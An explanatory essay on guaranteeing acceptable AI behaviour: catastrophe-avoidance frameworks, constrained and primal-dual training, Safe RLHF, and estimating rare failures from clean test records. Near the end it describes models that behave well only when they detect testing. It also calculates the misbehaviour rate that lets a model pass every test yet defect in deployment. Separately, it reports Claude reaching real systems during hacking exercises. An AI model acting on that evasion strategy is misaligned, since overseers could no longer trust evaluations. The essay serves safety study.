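# Whether high-performing training procedures can also guarantee acceptable behaviour

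## What would it mean to have high performance and guaranteed acceptable behaviour?

In machine learning, engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, the model, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until it does well on average across a large collection of examples. A model with an excellent average can still do something intolerable on an input that comes up once in a million times. Since at least 2016, AI safety researchers have asked whether a training procedure can guarantee both high average performance and behaviour that always stays within certain limits.

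Driverless taxis show the gap between high performance and guaranteed acceptable behaviour. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Yet its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, which Texas law forbids.

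Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had features to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo knew of twelve citations and no collisions. In November 2025 it released a fix so that moving out of a school bus's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for its flashing lights.

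The fix may not have worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Events like these barely change a crash rate averaged over 271 million miles, and those without a collision are not counted in it. Waymo did not specify in the filing how much of the fault lay in trained components and how much in hand-written rules, so the case is an imperfect example of the problem.

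### Training, deployment and distribution shift

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss on a batch of examples. When the model acts in an environment instead of labelling examples, training raises a reward instead. Deployment begins when people start using the finished model.

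The training examples come from some distribution, which describes how often each input turns up. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs in deployment follow a different distribution, and new streets or a new season can be enough to cause one.

The same difficulty arises with language models, though it is less visible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests their hacking ability with exercises in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In three incidents that Anthropic investigated, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the access open. Claude reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Exercises of this kind commonly include realistic details, so a response that is right in an exercise can be intolerable when the systems are real. The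 behaviour was also rare, with TechSpot reporting that the three incidents accounted for six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later counted four incidents, and a wider scan of transcripts found no others of similar severity.

### What counts as acceptable

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger treats acceptability as separate from good performance. He takes from the researcher Paul Christiano two conditions that any useful notion of acceptability has to meet. First, we should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder.

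These conditions tend to conflict. "Never be in a crash" would satisfy almost anyone, but no driver can promise it. A taxi can easily obey "Never exceed 200 miles an hour", but that rule doesn't prevent most of what people fear. "Stay put while the bus's red lights are flashing" does better on both counts within the small part of driving it covers, since it rules out a serious danger and requires only a short wait.

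Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable behaviour, along with failing to do anything interesting. For more advanced systems, the essay's candidates for acceptable behaviour are corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown from the people in charge), non-deception, and myopia, which roughly means pursuing only near-term objectives. The hope is that developers could stay competitive while applying advanced machine learning only where there is a clear notion of what is acceptable. This depends on the tasks as well as the technology, since many valuable tasks may have no such clear notion.

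### The conversion goal

Hubinger then describes the ideal as converting a training procedure that can reach arbitrary performance into one that can still do so, is not much harder to run, and enforces an acceptability guarantee.

The difficulty lies in achieving high performance, guaranteed acceptable behaviour and modest use of resources all at once, because any two are easy to achieve without the third. Ordinary training produces high performance with ordinary resources, but no guarantee. A taxi that never leaves the depot is guaranteed to behave acceptably, because doing nothing counts as acceptable, and it needs almost no resources, but it carries no passengers. Searching every situation a model could meet, and retraining after each failure, would in principle provide both performance and a guarantee, but the resources required would grow exponentially.

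Because the goal covers "arbitrary performance", one safe model for one task would not meet it. The conversion has to keep working as the underlying procedure produces stronger systems, including ones that their makers cannot easily check. The cost has to be low because a developer who spends heavily on safety may lose ground to one who does not. The size of this cost for current models, known as the alignment tax, is an empirical question.

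A more recent proposal has the same form but converts goals instead of training procedures. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance. A corrigible goal allows changes through designated channels. The method would make a goal acceptable in this one respect, but a training procedure would still have to produce a model that has the goal. Much of Hubinger's essay is about why this might not happen.

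### Learning with catastrophes

Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, written in 2016 and reposted in 2019, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In the model, an agent interacts with its environment over a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. During training, an oracle can label any transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle might be a quality-assurance analyst who reads transcripts. It can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the agent acts in the world. Once the agent is acting for real, it cannot consult the oracle because there is no time to review each action. A single catastrophic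 transcript then means immediate failure.

Two numbers then describe a learning algorithm: the probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward if no such failure occurs. In a variant with a separate training phase, only the later test counts, so catastrophes during training carry no penalty. The two numbers are kept separate because enough reward could make up for a catastrophe in a single combined score, much as moving out of the way could outweigh staying put in Waymo's faulty release.

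Christiano assumes that the task is possible, meaning that under some policies (rules for choosing actions) the transcript is never catastrophic *no matter what nature does*. Reinforcement learning usually aims to earn as much reward as the best policy in some class. Christiano aims slightly lower, to match the best of the policies in that class that never make a catastrophic decision.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this assumption is fairly strong. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle judges only what the agent observes, then for any observation the oracle would label catastrophic, some possible environment produces it whatever the agent does. Every policy fails in that environment, so no policy is safe in all environments. Keeping the assumption requires either limiting what the environment can do or letting the oracle judge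 the agent's actions as well.

A commenter called rmoehn replied that Christiano had already chosen to judge actions. The oracle sees the agent's actions, and it should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations that we have a right to expect it to handle. Shah answered that this weakens the guarantee from "never letting a catastrophe happen" to avoiding catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen, and that Christiano should have listed this as a property the oracle needs. rmoehn agreed. Shah seems right, though the weaker guarantee is also the only one an agent could meet, since other people and bad luck also affect what happens.

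Judging decisions is harder than judging outcomes, as one of the Austin incidents shows. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The outcome is easy for an oracle to judge, but an oracle for decisions has to settle whether the car, having already stopped, was entitled to rely on the answer. Decisions by powerful systems are even harder to judge, because a catastrophic action may look inoffensive to a human. Christiano proposes using a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system in training as the judge.

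### Three strengths of guarantee

"Guarantee" can mean several things, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let U(x) equal 1 if the model behaves unacceptably on input x, and 0 otherwise.

An average-case guarantee bounds the rate of failure over a stated distribution D:

P(U(x) = 1, for x drawn from D) ≤ ε.

If ε is one in a million and a fleet of cars handles ten million such inputs, the guarantee allows for ten failures.

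A high-confidence guarantee is about the training procedure. Because training relies on a random sample of data, an unlucky sample can lead it to return a bad model. The promise limits how often this happens:

P(the procedure returns a model that violates the stated bound) ≤ δ.

If δ is 0.05, up to one run in twenty may fail to meet the stated bound. That bound is often on an average, such as a failure rate below ε, so even a very small δ gives high confidence only in the average and still allows individual failures.

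A worst-case guarantee contains no probability:

U(x) = 0 for every x in a stated set S.

A worst-case guarantee over a set of inputs S holds under any distribution shift that stays inside S, so its usefulness depends on how much S contains. For example, a proof that covers every tiny alteration of one photograph guarantees nothing about a different photograph. Christiano's assumption about safe policies is also worst-case, with S covering everything nature might do. He scores an algorithm by a probability, which allows for methods that come close to a guarantee without reaching it.

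Many applications only need good average performance. If each decision matters little, developers can keep retraining the model on new inputs. When the inputs shift, the model does badly until it adapts, but the total damage stays small. The case for stronger guarantees depends on acts whose harm retraining cannot undo.

### Benign and malign failures

Even for those acts, Christiano does not ask for a guarantee against every failure. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it does not know how to handle a new situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the failure. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, although some are dangerous. He thinks malign failures are less likely and may be avoidable even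 in the worst case.

The line between benign and malign errors is not always sharp. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search optimizes for the wrong thing, and a benign error becomes something close to a malign one. The school-bus violations look benign because they began with a wrong prediction about traffic. Some might even count as honest mistakes under Hubinger's definition, which is a reason to state the forbidden acts explicitly rather than rely on the phrase "honest mistake". The Claude incidents are harder to classify because the hacking was competent and people had assigned the goal, but nobody had meant it to apply to those machines.

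Shah at first doubted that developers need to train against catastrophes, because even a fairly weak corrigible agent would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that without such training developers might get an agent that only looks corrigible on the training distribution and does something malign once deployed, and Shah accepted the point.

### Why a penalty in the loss is not enough

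The obvious remedy is to include acceptability in the training objective. The total loss on an input x becomes L(x) + λU(x), where L(x) is the ordinary, non-negative loss, U(x) counts the unacceptable acts, and λ is the penalty for each one. Hubinger expects almost any safe system to include something like this, but argues that it may not be enough on its own.

Suppose training reduces the average total loss over D to c. The penalty contributes at most c to that average, so the failure rate over D is at most c/λ. This is only an average-case guarantee. Increasing λ tightens the bound if c grows proportionally less than λ, but no finite λ brings the bound to zero while some ordinary loss remains.

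The problem is worse in practice because training measures the loss on a finite sample. If a model fails on one input in ten million, a sample of a million inputs has only about a one-in-ten chance of including such an input. If the sample doesn't include one, the penalty adds nothing to the measured loss, however large λ is.

The bound also holds only for D. If a kind of input makes up one ten-millionth of training and one hundredth of deployment, a model that fails on all such inputs and no others will fail 100,000 times as often in deployment as in training, without having changed. If the input never occurs in training, the bound doesn't limit what the model does with it.

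Hubinger adds two reasons that concern what a model may learn internally. First, a model that plans may end up with an objective that differs from the loss it was trained on, which is known as the inner alignment problem. Its skill at planning might then carry over to new situations while its good objective does not, causing a malign failure. Second, a sufficiently capable model might learn to behave well only during training. A low penalty would then be poor evidence of how the model will behave in deployment, and nobody may be able to construct in advance the input that triggers the bad behaviour.

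A penalty with any finite λ also allows a large enough gain in ordinary performance to outweigh an unacceptable act. Training can avoid this particular tradeoff by treating the limit on failures as a constraint that the model has to meet, however much performance it loses.

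## Does adding a constraint make learning harder?

In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) proved that a training procedure that has to meet a constraint needs about as much data as one that only has to perform well. Their theorem only concerns data, and a constraint can still require more computation or reduce performance.

### The constrained learning problem

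Let ℓ₀ be a model's ordinary loss, and let ℓ₁ measure something the developer wants to limit, such as harm. The constrained learning problem is to find the model f in some class H that solves

minimise E[ℓ₀(f)] subject to E[ℓ₁(f)] ≤ c.

The class might contain every setting of a particular neural network's parameters. A model that meets the constraint is feasible. The two averages can use different distributions, which helps with rare situations. For example, a taxi company could measure ordinary driving over all trips and harm only over encounters with school buses. A problem can also have several constraints, including pointwise ones, which limit the loss on each input instead of the average loss.

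Learning theorists usually define learnability as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnability. A class of models is PAC learnable if some procedure, given enough examples from any distribution, returns a model whose loss is within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. Chamon and Ribeiro also require that the same model exceed no limit c by more than ε. In the terms used earlier, this is a high-confidence guarantee about an average.

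Their theorem states that every class that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them. The number of examples needed from each distribution is of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

which matches the formula for ordinary learning. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. With this many examples, the average loss on the sample is close to the true average for every model in the class at once. A model that meets the limit on the sample therefore comes close to meeting it on the whole distribution.

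Under the formula, the number of examples needed depends far more on precision (ε) than on confidence (δ). Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds less than 5 to the numerator, which is negligible if d is in the thousands. Halving ε quadruples the number of examples. If harm may average at most 0.02, ε has to be well below 0.02 to be useful, and an ε of 0.002 multiplies the numerator by 250,000. For large neural networks, d is typically at least as large as the number of adjustable weights, so the formula would require far more data than anyone has. Ordinary learning theory gives equally pessimistic estimates for networks that work well in practice. The theorem is therefore better evidence that constraints require little extra data than that any particular network will meet its limits.

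### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares the returned model with the best model that satisfies the constraints, which may perform much worse than the best model overall. In one of Chamon and Ribeiro's experiments, an image classifier reached 93.5% accuracy on pictures of clothing but misclassified every test picture after an attacker made small changes to the pixels. Constraining the loss on altered pictures made the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered ones.

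Some constraints don't reduce performance. In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained language models to turn questions into database queries, with constraints such as that 95% of the queries must run without error. Their smaller model answered 82.0% of questions correctly on one benchmark, compared with 79.3% for their rerun of a method that uses a hand-designed reward. A query that doesn't run can't be correct, so meeting this constraint also helps with the task. But limits on harm often conflict with a chatbot's task of helping users, because some users want harmful help.

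The theorem also assumes that one can find the best feasible model in the class. For neural networks this is a non-convex problem, which means roughly that the search can get stuck on a model that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Gradient descent often finds a network with low loss anyway, but it does not ensure that the network meets a constraint, and there is usually no simple way to move an infeasible network to the nearest feasible one. Chamon and Ribeiro note that even finding a feasible network may be hard.

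### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Developers often avoid this search by subtracting a fixed penalty for harm from the reward, but this can go wrong. Suppose harm may average at most 0.02. Policy A earns an average reward of 1.0 and causes average harm of 0.10, while policy B earns 0.8 and causes harm of 0.01.

Policy A exceeds the harm limit of 0.02, and B is below it. The best solution is to choose between them at random. If A runs a fraction p of the time, average harm is 0.01 + 0.09p, which reaches the limit when p is one ninth. This mixture earns 0.8 + 0.2/9, or about 0.822.

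Now suppose the developer instead maximises reward minus a penalty times harm:

| Penalty | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.780 | A | 0.10 |
| 2.22 | 0.778 | 0.778 | any mixture | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.750 | 0.775 | B | 0.01 |

With a penalty of 2, A alone scores highest, but it causes five times the permitted harm. Raising the penalty to 2.5 makes B alone score highest, which gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At 0.2/0.09, or about 2.22, every mixture scores the same, so the score doesn't identify the right one. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that a fixed weight is always good enough.

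The value 2.22 is the Lagrange multiplier of this problem, which is the rate at which the reward rises as the limit is loosened. Loosening the limit from 0.02 to 0.03 would allow A to run two ninths of the time and raise the reward by about 0.022 (2.22 × 0.01).

Fixed penalties can be a practical choice. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning, accepts that penalties fit standard training software and are often an adequate baseline. It also accepts that solvers for constrained problems may oscillate or diverge when training neural networks. It objects to turning a non-negotiable requirement into a tradeoff for convenience.

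### Primal-dual training

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the constraint into one expression. For the two policies it is

L = reward − λ(harm − 0.02), with λ ≥ 0.

The problem is like a game in which one player picks the policy to make L large and the other picks λ to make it small. If the policy breaks the limit, the second player can lower L without bound by raising λ, so the first player's best move is the best policy that stays within the limit.

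The dual problem reverses the order of the two optimizations. It first maximizes L over policies for each λ, then minimizes that maximum over λ. In the example, the maximum is the larger of 1 − 0.08λ (policy A) and 0.8 + 0.01λ (policy B). It is lowest at λ = 2.22, where it equals 0.822, the same as the reward of the best mixture.

Primal-dual training approximates this game by alternating between the model's weights, which are the primal variables, and the multiplier, which is the dual variable:

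1. Hold λ fixed and train the model to increase reward minus λ times harm.
2. Measure the model's average harm on a sample.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(harm − limit)), where η is a step size, and return to the first step.

The multiplier λ rises while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose η is 5 and λ starts at 2.20. Training picks A, whose harm exceeds the limit by 0.08, so λ rises to 2.60. Training then picks B, which is 0.01 under the limit, and λ falls by 0.05 a round. After eight rounds of B, λ is back at 2.20 and the cycle repeats. Training therefore picks A in one round out of nine, which matches A's share in the best mixture. But a developer who deploys only the latest model gets either A or B, depending on when training stops, and A exceeds the limit.

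### The duality gap and rich model classes

If the developer can't randomise, the best feasible policy is B, with a reward of 0.8. The dual problem still gives 0.822. The difference of 0.022 is the duality gap. As long as there is a gap, solving the dual problem does not solve the original one.

Rich model classes shrink the gap because a single flexible model can mix A and B by acting like A on one ninth of the inputs and like B on the rest. If no single input has a noticeable share of the probability, a rich enough class can split the inputs in any proportion. Even when the losses are non-convex, the achievable combinations of reward and harm then form a convex set, without the holes that cause a gap.

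Real networks are not infinitely flexible, and Chamon and Ribeiro bound how much this costs. Their primal-dual learner may fall short of the best feasible performance by a fixed amount, on top of the error from limited data:

ε₀ = (1 + ‖μ‖ + ‖λ‖)Mν.

Here ν is the network's error in approximating any function in a larger, convex class, and M limits how fast the losses change with the model's output. ‖μ‖ and ‖λ‖ measure the total size of the multipliers on the average and pointwise constraints. A bigger network reduces ν but usually increases d, so it needs more data. Stricter constraints have larger multipliers, which magnify the remaining error. Chen and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for language models.

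Chamon and Ribeiro's result assumes that the losses are bounded and convex, and that some model meets the constraints with slack. Their convergence theorem also assumes that each round of training comes close to the best possible model for the current multipliers. In their experiments, they instead updated the multipliers after each pass through the data. They acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer applies, but report good results. An income predictor that had changed its answer for about 8% of people when their recorded gender was reversed became insensitive to gender for over 99% of the test set.

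### Removing the remaining gap

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) removes the ε₀ term with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a term for the square of the violation. In the two-policy example, all mixtures tie when λ is 2.22. Subtracting α(harm − 0.02)² breaks the tie, and the one-in-nine mixture alone scores highest. If mixtures are unavailable, setting λ to zero and α above about 31 penalises A's violation enough that B scores higher. The dual value then falls to 0.8, which closes the gap.

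This also makes it easier to decide when to stop training, since the latest model approaches the best model that meets the constraint, without averaging over rounds. Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The share of predictions that changed when they switched a defendant's gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. Picking at random among the models from successive rounds of the ordinary method was about as fair and accurate, but it requires storing and deploying many models.

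The stronger theorem needs stronger assumptions. The losses must be twice differentiable, and their slopes and curvatures at the optimum must satisfy conditions that are hard to check for a neural network. Each round of training must also come ever closer to the global minimum, which still requires a non-convex search.

In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) keep the ordinary Lagrangian but use a class of functions rich enough to approximate almost any other function, and let the learner use more of that class as the data grows. The duality gap is then zero even with non-convex losses, and with enough data the learner can find the best achievable loss to any desired precision.

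Knowing the best achievable loss does not provide a model that achieves it within the limits. Rahimi and colleagues show that the multipliers determine only an average of the harm across several equally good models. For example, policies A and B are equally good at λ = 2.22, and we can tell from the multiplier only that some mixture of them has an average harm of 0.02. Rahimi and colleagues call any remaining violation the closure-realization gap. The gap is zero when the dual value changes smoothly around the best multiplier, but in the two-policy example the dual value has a kink there. More data does not remove a nonzero gap.

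They also prove that when the class is this rich, no single number of examples is enough for every distribution, even without constraints. A developer who does not know the distribution therefore can't calculate in advance how much data will be enough. The answer is less simple than the 2020 theorem suggests, although the difficulty comes from the richness of the class as well as the constraint.

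### Safe RLHF

Language model training has the same structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Each preference has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had people judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. They then trained the language model to maximise average reward subject to a limit on average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight on cost as the measured cost changed.

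The Safe RLHF team compared its adaptive multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's own evaluation set, and helpfulness improved too. These gains weren't due to the constraint alone, because from the second round on the team also added prompts that had defeated earlier versions of the model.

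The constraint is only as reliable as the cost model, which correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the last round. The cost model is trained to fit both rankings of responses and labels of safe or unsafe, and these can conflict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example with about five responses to a prompt, in which the rankings outweigh the labels and the best-fitting cost model gives a positive cost to a response that people had labelled safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

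### One-shot and last-iterate methods

Primal-dual training of a language model is expensive and can be unstable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the multiplier before training begins. They use the fact that RLHF normally includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. This makes the best policy for any λ available as a formula: take the reference model's probability for each response y to a prompt x, multiply it by

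exp((r(x, y) + λh(x, y)) / β),

and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the reward and h is the safety score minus the required level.

The dual problem then becomes a smooth, convex function of λ. Developers can estimate this function from a fixed set of scored responses, find the best λ, and then train the language model once with that λ fixed. Huang and colleagues illustrated the estimation with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

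A fixed multiplier can work here because the pull towards the reference model breaks the tie that made this approach fail in the two-policy example. If the reference model picks A and B equally often and β is 0.05, a multiplier of about 3.38 selects the one-in-nine mixture. The developer still has to solve the constrained problem to find this multiplier, which changes with the limit, the reference model and β.

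The theorems assume that some policy meets every constraint with slack, that safety scores are bounded and that no constraint is redundant. They also let the policy be any probability distribution over responses, but a real network can only approximate the best one.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep the alternating updates but aim to stop the cycling. Their method predicts how the model and the multiplier will change next and corrects each update accordingly. In their experiments, they update the multiplier using twice its current gradient minus the previous one, which damps the swings. They prove that the latest model, not just an average over rounds, converges to the optimum at a geometric rate.

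This proof also requires slack and bounded rewards, and the reference model must give every allowed response a positive probability. For a policy with a limited set of weights, the proof guarantees only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues' method had higher reward and better safety scores than ordinary primal-dual training. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, so the comparison is better evidence that their method tolerates bad settings than that it outperforms a well-tuned ordinary method.

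*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves another theorem, which needs no fitted reward model. The method directly uses people's judgments of which of two interactions is better and whether an interaction is harmful, and it converges to the global optimum at a known rate. But the proof assumes a finite set of situations and actions and a policy that can represent every possible choice in each situation, which is far from how a language model works.

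### When the measurement is wrong

None of these theorems helps if the measured harm differs from the real harm. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% each on harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. The automated scorer used to measure both overestimated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points.

If a scorer overestimates a rate by b and the multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the true rate equals the limit minus b. Here that would require an impossible refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to answer, although the model was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests. The rate of harmful responses to adversarial test prompts fell only from 8.9% without limits to 7.6% with them. It fell to 4.8% after Han corrected the scorer using labelled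 responses.

Han also found that the multiplier can rise with no effect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their scores to a standard spread, which cancels the extra weight on harm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by rescaling reward and cost separately before combining them. Han's best results use that approach.

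The limit applies only to the training distribution. On HADES, a set of attacks that Han left out of training, the corrected limits cut harmful responses from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above the 10% allowed on training prompts.

### What an average allows

Dai and colleagues first formulated the goal of Safe RLHF as requiring every response to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe.

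When a constraint applies to the average cost, very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although its second answer is unsafe. They also trained a real model that started with an average cost within the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint.

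Peng and colleagues count negative costs as zero, so that safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. The average can then be zero only if no response has a positive cost. This reduced the number of unsafe responses, but they call finding a model with an average of zero "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)" and aim instead for safety on nearly all prompts.

Scoring each act as 0 (harmless) or 1 (harmful) prevents this kind of compensation, but the limit still permits some harmful acts, and a rude reply counts the same as a death. Even the pointwise constraints in Chamon and Ribeiro's theory can fail on a set of inputs whose total probability is ε, and a failure on any one of those inputs could be a disaster.

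## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

A million tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million uses, which matters if people then use the model a billion times. Hubinger's essay includes a simple estimate of the risk that remains when testing has found no failures.

### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably on any one step, and assume the steps are independent. The chance of n acceptable steps in a row is then pⁿ. Hubinger starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. By Bayes' rule, the density of p after n acceptable steps is proportional to pⁿ. The density must integrate to one, so it is (n + 1)pⁿ.

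The chance that the next m steps are all acceptable is the average of pᵐ over this density:

∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1).

The chance of at least one unacceptable act is therefore

ε = 1 − (n + 1)/(m + n + 1) = m/(m + n + 1).

After a million acceptable steps, the risk of a failure is about 0.1% over the next 1,000 steps, 50% over the next million and 99.9% over the next billion. Keeping the risk at 0.1% takes about 1,000 tests for every step of deployment, so a service that answers a billion queries a day would need a trillion tests to cover one day.

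This estimate depends on the prior. Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, since it gives an untested model an even chance of failing on its first step. A confidence bound doesn't need a prior. A model with a failure rate of three in a million would have only about a 5% chance of getting through a million tests without a failure, so a clean record rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. That bound still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion steps. Neither calculation gives developers failures to train against, because a clean record contains none.

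The risk falls if it takes several failures to do harm. Hubinger's rough approximation is εᵈ if harm requires d failures at any time during deployment, and εᵈ/mᵈ⁻¹ if they have to come one after another. With the uniform prior and a million clean tests, the risks for one and two failures are:

| Steps in deployment | At least one failure | At least two failures | Two failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
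| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% | 2 in a million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Being able to survive one failure makes a system much safer in a short deployment but hardly safer in a very long one. The risk stays low over a billion steps only if harm requires consecutive failures, and even then it depends heavily on the failures being independent.

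### When tests and deployment differ

The formula assumes that every step has the same probability of failure, in testing and in deployment. Hubinger notes that ensuring this would seem to require that the model cannot detect any difference between the two. Something as simple as the date can reveal to the model that it has been deployed.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its test results are no evidence about deployment. In effect n is zero, so the formula gives a 99.9% risk over 1,000 steps instead of 0.1%. This figure mostly reflects the pessimistic prior, but the tests now give no reason to revise that prior. The extreme case is a trigger that testers cannot produce at all.

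A model can also pass the tests without recognising them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a model that misbehaves at random, rarely enough to survive training but often enough to misbehave eventually in deployment. Hubinger calculates the best rate of misbehaviour for a model that gains only if it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once in deployment. If p is its chance of behaving acceptably at each step, over n tests and m steps of deployment, such a model maximises pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). Its chance of misbehaving in deployment is then m/(m + n), almost the same as before. With a million tests and a billion steps of deployment, it would misbehave about once in 145 million steps, with a 99.3% chance of passing every test and a 99.9% chance of misbehaving afterwards.

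Failures may also be correlated. For example, all six test runs in which Claude reached real systems depended on internet access that was open by mistake. Correlation makes a clean record less informative. If a million tests consist of 1,000 variations on each of 1,000 situations, and all variations of a situation turn out the same way, then n is really 1,000. The risk of at least one failure in the next 1,000 new situations is then 50%, compared with 0.1% if all million tests were independent. Correlation also weakens the protection we get when harm requires several failures, since whatever caused the first may cause the second.

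### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that nearly always leads to a refusal may occasionally lead to a harmful answer. An ordinary safety test records only whether the answer to each query was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a query leads to a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability. Researchers can often measure this probability even if no test has produced a harmful answer.

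Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest in the test set using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They assume that −log(elicitation probability) for the riskiest query falls as a power of the number of queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If every further tenfold increase does the same, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%.

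Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models, using queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, were too low 72% of the time.

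Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 test queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

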